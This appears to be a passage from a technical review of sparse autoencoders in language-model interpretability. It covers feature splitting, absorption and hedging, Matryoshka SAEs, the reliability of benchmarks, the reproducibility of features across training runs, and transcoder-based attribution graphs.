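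The three scores are on average about 30% higher than those of an earlier method, which selects features by how much they promote a related set of tokens. The 52.52% that Wang and colleagues report is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features, not one method's gain over the other.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interpretability scores therefore barely help identify the SAE whose best features steer well. Measuring a feature's effect on the output is more useful for this than reading its description.

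Even so, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE features gave more precise control than the models' own neurons for suppressing chosen concepts in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, when the relevant values were reduced partway instead of set to zero. Neurons are an easier baseline to beat than the one in the probing studies, which compared the SAE code with a direction fitted to the whole activation.

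## Why do features split, merge and absorb one another?

An SAE's features depend on the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, or leave a general feature that unexpectedly fails to activate in some cases where it applies. A smaller dictionary may mix two concepts in a single feature. Each of these changes can lower the training loss, so reconstruction can improve while coefficients become harder to interpret.

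### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same small model. In one of their examples, a smaller dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one had three separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text (described in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

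Splitting can be harmless if the size of the dictionary only sets the level of detail. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for tokens that begin with L in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Combining them gives a single detector for the letter. Adding the second feature raised a probe's F1 score by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01.

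Splitting does more damage if it leaves no feature for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for periods, commas and question marks. Each narrower feature's direction then includes the general punctuation direction, so the SAE can still rebuild the activation. But no coefficient represents punctuation in general, even if the model's later layers use that concept.

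### How absorption saves a coefficient

In feature absorption, a general feature remains but doesn't fire where a more specific feature has taken over its direction. Chanin and colleagues explain this with the word "short". Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, with s the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short". If we ignore everything else in the activation, it is s + t for "short" and s for every other word that starts with S.

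A dictionary with the directions s and t needs two features to represent "short". A dictionary with the directions s and s + t needs only one, and it still reconstructs every word exactly. The first feature must then be inactive on "short". An encoder can do this by giving that feature the weights s − t, which makes its sum for "short" (s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Training can get there gradually. Let the first feature have encoder weights s − δt and the second feature the direction t + δs, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the coefficients are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

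(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

for every δ. The error stays at zero, while the average L1 penalty is proportional to

P(other S words) + (2 − δ) P("short")

which falls as δ rises. If "short" makes up 5% of the inputs and other S words 20%, full absorption lowers this sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1, which SAE training usually prevents. If its length is held at 1, the coefficients on "short" add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. This reduction is smaller, but training still favors full absorption. TopK SAEs don't penalize this sum, but absorption frees one of their k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on synthetic data.

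Both round trips are exact here. The activation s + t becomes the code (0, 1), which decodes to s + t and encodes to (0, 1) again. Yet the coefficient for "starts with S" is zero on a word that starts with S, and deleting the "short" feature also deletes the information about spelling. The identifiability theorem of Nelson and colleagues does not cover this case, because two inputs that share "short" always share "starts with S".

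Absorption is often only partial. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary in synthetic data. When the specific feature was also present, the general feature's coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.22, or to zero if the general feature's true strength was only 0.75. When they let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time, the coefficient fell only to 0.67. A weak coefficient can therefore mean either that a concept is weakly present or that another feature represents most of it.

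### Absorption in a spelling task

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word. They fitted a probe for each letter to the residual stream at the word's position, then found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and none detected first letters as well as the probes did. The letter features in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but fired more on words that began with other letters.

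In one SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a detector for S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's cosine. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Deleting feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than deleting any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relied on the first-letter information that feature 1085 had absorbed.

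The absorption rate is the share of words that are absorbed, among those the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the letter's main features are inactive on it and one other feature, which contains some of the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with wider dictionaries and sparser codes. Bussmann and colleagues later found that about half of these words (a rate of 0.49) were absorbed in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40.

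The original measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly or several features share the letter's direction. It also works only up to layer 17, because after that layer attention moves information about the letter to the position where the model answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, avoids this limit by measuring how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes, without deleting anything. In Shi and colleagues' summary of its results for more than 200 SAEs, going from 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for all seven designs and worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE.

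A letter feature can fail to fire on a token even when no other feature has absorbed that token. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But its ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 had not learned the letter, so the main features fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other feature absorbed the rest.

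Absorption makes edits unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gave for a word by turning off the feature for the correct letter and turning on the feature for another. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others, and it worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000. Spelling is an unusual case because every word implies its first letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

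### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption, but an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens because representing two concepts imperfectly can give a smaller error than representing one perfectly.

Suppose the dictionary has room for only one feature, 30% of activations are s, 10% are s + t, and the rest are zero. The encoder and decoder use the same weights and have no biases. If the feature's direction is s, the SAE reconstructs s exactly and leaves a squared error of 1 on s + t, for an average of 0.10. Tilting the direction 17 degrees toward t lowers the average to 0.07, the smallest possible value. But s now decodes to about 0.92s + 0.28t, so the reconstruction of every S word other than "short" contains some of the "short" direction. The feature's coefficient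 also now differs between the two activations: it is 0.96 on s and 1.25 on s + t.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the tilted feature fires no more often. If two concepts are only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If they tend to exclude each other, the feature takes on a negative amount of the missing concept, and the penalty again doesn't help.

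| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Concepts with their own feature | Both | Only one |
| Gets worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Effect on the general feature | Encoder weights change, direction does not | Both change in the same way |

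The last row suggests a way to measure hedging in real SAEs. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and, as a control, trained a copy for the same time without the extra features. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

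In another test, they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The old feature had apparently contained some of the narrower concept of style sheets until that concept had its own feature.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

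If larger dictionaries only split existing features, a small dictionary would still cover everything the larger ones do, in less detail. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching, and measuring the change in reconstruction error. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

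If adding a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one reduces the error, the feature supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error increases, the combined SAE is counting the same content twice, and the new feature should replace the related features in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too much computing, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by their cosine similarity to the closest match in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, they treated features with a similarity below 0.7 as novel and the rest as refined versions of existing features.

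Novel and refined features were both common. In the step from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Where this feature fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding the novel features and then swapping in the refined ones gradually turned each SAE into the next, and both steps reduced the error on average.

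Some refined features resembled several features of the smaller SAE, which splitting alone would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each color and one for each shape has six features and uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine and uses only one. Sparsity therefore favors the larger dictionary, even if the model represents color and shape independently. The larger dictionary reconstructs the activation just as well, but it has no separate feature for blue.

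To see whether large SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which takes another SAE's feature directions as its inputs. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 feature directions in a GPT-2 SAE. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

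When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the listed components do not fully account for the Einstein feature.

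Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and cannot be broken down further. Their smaller SAEs are incomplete, and many features of the larger ones can be broken down, so no size they tried qualifies. This is evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find the model's own units, though they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. It does not show that the model has no such units, and they leave that question open. They advise choosing a dictionary size for each task.

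### Circles and other curves

All of these examples assume that a concept is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines features that need several directions. Such a feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude could be separate features if they vary independently. A point on a circle cannot be split this way, because its two coordinates constrain each other.

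To find such features, they grouped SAE directions with high cosine similarity to one another and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models used these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

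An SAE could reconstruct every point on a circle exactly with four directions, two per axis, but most points would need two active features. Sparsity favors placing many directions around the circle and using only the nearest one. The average squared error is then 18% of the squared length with four directions, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. With more directions, each feature covers a shorter arc and its coefficient stays closer to 1 whenever it fires. The code then shows the position on the circle only by which feature is active, so a reader sees 24 separate features instead of one quantity.

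*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* also works out how many concepts a dictionary finds if common curves keep attracting directions. The answer depends on the exponents α, for how quickly concepts become rarer, and β, for how quickly the error on a curve falls. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size M. If β is smaller, it grows only as

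M^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single curved feature and β far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. The error would still follow a power law, so we could not detect the problem just by watching the error fall.

The evidence conflicts on whether this happens in practice. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. When strength also varied, the benefit ended at about two directions per dimension, enough to span the space. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of the i-th most common feature fell roughly as i^−0.57 and i^−0.74. The paper infers that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But if frequency is proportional to i^−(1+α), as in the model, these slopes make α negative, which would rule out the harmful case. A more speculative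 estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34, which would allow it.

If many features crowd along a curve, the dictionary should also contain many nearly parallel directions. The Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B contained few. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE examined closely, all of these neighbors were dead.

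A circle of activations may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late hour moves the representation of a day toward the previous or next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed this shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation with the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in a direction that separated early from late hours, outside that plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

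Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each of the seven days and large between them, and activations from ordinary text clustered around the days. Seven separate features could therefore describe nearly all the weekday activations that occur, although they would not show the order of the days. They tested only one circle, and other curves may be continuous.

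### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption without requiring a smaller dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

In the spelling example, suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the feature fires on "short", the squared error is 1, because only t is missing from the reconstruction. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, the extra error raises the loss more than removing one coefficient lowers it, so the general feature keeps firing.

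At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer than training the ordinary one. At higher L0, the language model's loss was similar with either SAE's reconstructions spliced in, so the small drop in variance explained did little harm to the model's behavior. The Matryoshka features were about as easy to describe as the ordinary ones.

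Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of how well an SAE isolates concepts. These gains are weaker evidence, because Shi and colleagues cite an audit that recommends against using either test. On one of the tests, a dictionary with known true directions and exact coefficients scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues also report that on synthetic data with no hierarchy among the features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03% of the true directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. The nested loss can therefore severely impair recovery when the data lack the hierarchy it was designed for.

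Even with a hierarchy, the small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. In the one-feature example, the inner reconstruction error is lowest when the direction for "starts with S" tilts toward "short". Absorption pushes the encoder weights away from "short", so Chanin and colleagues proposed balancing the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a synthetic test with one inner dictionary, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features.

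In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each of five nested dictionaries about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and on probes limited to a few features, and absorption remained low. But the right balance differs between features, so one weight per dictionary cannot always cancel both effects. They suggest learning a separate weight for each feature.

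## Does accurate reconstruction show that the right features were found?

Accurate reconstruction alone does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. On synthetic data, SAEs can explain about 70% of the variance and still miss nearly all of the true features. For real activations, whose true features are unknown, researchers compare trained SAEs with partly random ones, or check whether separate training runs find the same features.

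### Recovery in synthetic data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and L0, then counted how many true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one learned direction.

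When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (three out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a second test, features appeared in anywhere from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to the range found with SAEs in language models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

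Wrong directions can reconstruct activations this well because the dictionary has so many directions to choose from. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 comes fairly close to almost any activation. TopK's near-perfect score in the first test shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other training methods are at fault. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of directions used for each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

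The test is harsh in one respect, because a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with its closest neighbor. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) lowers that figure to 0.15 by using 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but it makes the features correlated and arranges many of them in hierarchies. In its tests, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite relatively poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time to fit what the earlier picks left over, reconstructed activations better without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit the interference between overlapping features. That might also explain why Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder reduced the error but made training runs agree less.

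Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, came first, and Matryoshka came last. The SAEs that reconstructed better mostly recovered features better too, but good reconstruction did not guarantee a minimum level of recovery. One JumpReLU SAE explained 89% of the variance, yet the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest learned direction was only 0.50.

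### When the true dictionary has the larger error

The SAEs in the first of these experiments had the correct L0. If L0 is too low, the true dictionary can reconstruct activations worse than a wrong one. For example, suppose two perpendicular features of size 1 occur together on 50% of activations, each occurs alone on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two features but may use only one per activation.

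With the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE loses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.5. Changing the second direction to (0.707, 0.707) lets the SAE reconstruct (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly, leaving a squared error of 0.5 only on (0, 1). The average error falls tenfold to 0.05, but the second true feature no longer has its own direction. Feature hedging has a similar cause, except that the limit is on how many features the dictionary has rather than how many may fire at once.

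*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with the wrong features can have a lower reconstruction error than the true features at the same L0. In a test with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from it moves away. In a smaller example, lowering L0 from the correct value of 2 to 1.8 was enough to make the SAE mix features together. Each learned direction included a positive amount of any feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to.

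Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many of the learned directions stayed correct. An SAE that started training with too high an L0 recovered the true features once L0 came down to 11, but one that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover when L0 rose.

These results undermine the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. When L0 is below the correct value, researchers using this method would reject a perfect SAE.

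The correct L0 for real models is unknown, and there may not be a single correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of learned directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their synthetic data. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes on a few features worked best near the same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may mix correlated features. But this evidence is indirect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one.

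### Trained SAEs and partly random ones

To test whether the standard benchmarks can identify a good dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some of their weights fixed at random values. If the benchmarks reward learned features, these SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones. They used three versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
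- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The probing test measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a property such as a text's language. Random guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, copies feature coefficients from one word to another, for example to change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its output for the language spoken there as French. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160.

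| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, again judged from written descriptions, and the soft-frozen one scored about 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder scored the 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored the 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing.

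The baselines are also less random than they sound. Descriptions and probes depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained in both versions with a constrained decoder. A soft-frozen direction can also change substantially. It can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The frozen encoder is the stricter test of interpretability and probing, and it did worse on both. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

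Training improves SAEs, but less than one would hope. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered three layers of two models. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20.

The experiment casts more doubt on the tests than on SAEs. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. Probing has a different weakness, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against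 SAEs as a paradigm".

### What the benchmarks can detect

Small differences between SAEs may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder differ by 0.029, although they averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can detect a difference of 0.004.

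A repeatable test might still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their test scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Probing scores tracked recovery reasonably well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 for features the SAEs had room to learn. But they stop distinguishing SAEs long before recovery is perfect. When probes could use 16 SAE features, they detected individual true features with over 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

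Two other tests did much worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes features to remove a bias from a probe, such as an association between doctors and men. Targeted probe perturbation deletes features to disrupt one probe without affecting others. When these tests deleted 500 features, scores on both fell as training went on, which would suggest that untrained SAEs are better. At that setting, spurious correlation removal scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true recovery. Matryoshka SAEs made large gains on these two tests, which Chanin's audit advises against using.

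Comparing similar SAEs is harder still. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 scores were reliable enough to tell the variants apart. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether the features are right.

### Agreement between training runs

If two SAEs had both found all the true features, their dictionaries would match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

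Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% after nine runs on Pythia. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did.

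Features found in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but many were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The unshared features could still be right, because if the model has far more features than the dictionary can hold, each run could find a different selection of them.

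*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual features recur across 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Under a looser matching rule based only on decoder directions, the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of deleting random stable and unstable features from the code. They deleted four times as many unstable features because those fire less often. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often (39% against 11%), while stable features more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

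The unstable features did not recur individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. Identifiability theory predicts this when the data determine a subspace but not the directions within it. The subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some of the overlap would occur by chance.

### One dominant direction

In many models, early MLP layers create a direction that dominates the variance. This direction inflates variance explained, and Delisle and Tan show that it also makes the features that appear most important the least likely to recur.

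The inflation follows the formula given earlier. The unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share, where w is that direction's share of the total variance. The formula was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models tested.

The dominant direction affects the reported unexplained share more in some public SAEs than in others. The unexplained share outside that direction was typically 2.1 times the reported share for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For Qwen-Scope, the ratio was about 99 on all tokens, but it fell to about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan excluded activation vectors of extreme length, as the Qwen Team had done in training.

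To study the second effect, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature's coefficient to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. Of 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

An SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways, so two SAEs can reconstruct the same activation exactly with different features. For example, if the activation is (10, 0, 0), where the first axis is dominant, one SAE might use the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) with coefficients of 8.33 each, so that their second entries cancel. Another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) with the same coefficients. Both reconstructions are exact, but each direction in one dictionary has a cosine of only 0.36 with each direction in the other.

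Such features also look more important than they are. Deleting the first feature of the first pair leaves (5, −6.67, 0), which has a large second entry that the original activation lacked. In four models, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. This alone caused 88% to 100% of the increase in loss from deleting the whole feature, so most of the damage comes from breaking the cancellation.

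TopK does not penalize large coefficients, so it does not favor a single feature along the dominant direction, which would need a coefficient of 10, over a pair whose coefficients add up to 16.7. An L1 penalty favors the single feature because its coefficient is smaller than the pair's total. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or error.

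Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In models where the top features had been less reproducible than average, this raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The error on the rest of the activation also fell, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, it worked about as well to exclude features that point partly along the dominant direction when ranking. The two Gemma 2 models hardly needed either remedy, since 87% and 92% of their top features already recurred.

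Removing the dominant direction hardly improved agreement across the whole dictionary in most models. Only 44% to 68% of all features recurred afterward, and in GPT-2 the share fell from 47% to 44%.

Higher agreement between runs would not prove that the features were right either. In Pythia-1.4B, the strongest L1 penalty raised agreement across the dictionary from 63% to 93%. But only about eight features then fired per activation, and the dictionary left 54% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, up from 23%. With so few active features, separate runs could agree because they all learned the same mixtures of correlated features.

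## Do the features follow the model's own computation?

The features follow the model's own computation only in part. An SAE describes an activation but does not show how the model's layers computed it. Researchers study the computation by replacing layers with transcoders and tracing how one feature leads to another. The replacements often produce the right output, but they can compute it through steps that the model doesn't take.

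### From describing activations to replacing layers

If one SAE is trained on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, an input feature affects an output feature through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect depends on which other features are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons with features that predict the layer's output from its input. Its decoder adds each active feature's direction to the residual stream, and the encoders of later transcoders take weighted sums of the stream. Apart from attention and normalization, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is therefore its coefficient times a fixed weight, which is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder weights.

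Using a layer's input can also help to find the right directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder trained on the MLP layer had 3.8 times less error than an SAE trained on the layer's output, and the average cosine similarity between the known vectors and the transcoder's closest directions was 53% higher than for the SAE. The test favors transcoders, because a layer with few active neurons already has the same form as a transcoder.

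In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′)

where a^(ℓ′) lists the coefficients of the features that read layer ℓ′, and the sum runs over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5% and used 88 features per token on average. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7% and used 235.

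The full replacement model, which uses the CLT in place of every MLP, matched the 18-layer model's top prediction only half the time. The test excluded easy predictions by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues use the error-corrected version, called the local replacement model.

### Attribution graphs

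An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the reconstruction errors. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's coefficient and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between the two, through the residual stream and through attention. With attention and normalization frozen, a feature's incoming edges add up to its encoder's sum, apart from any bias. If a feature receives 1.2 from one feature, 0.5 from a token and 0.3 from an error node, 15% of its input has no explanation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trail ends there. On a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

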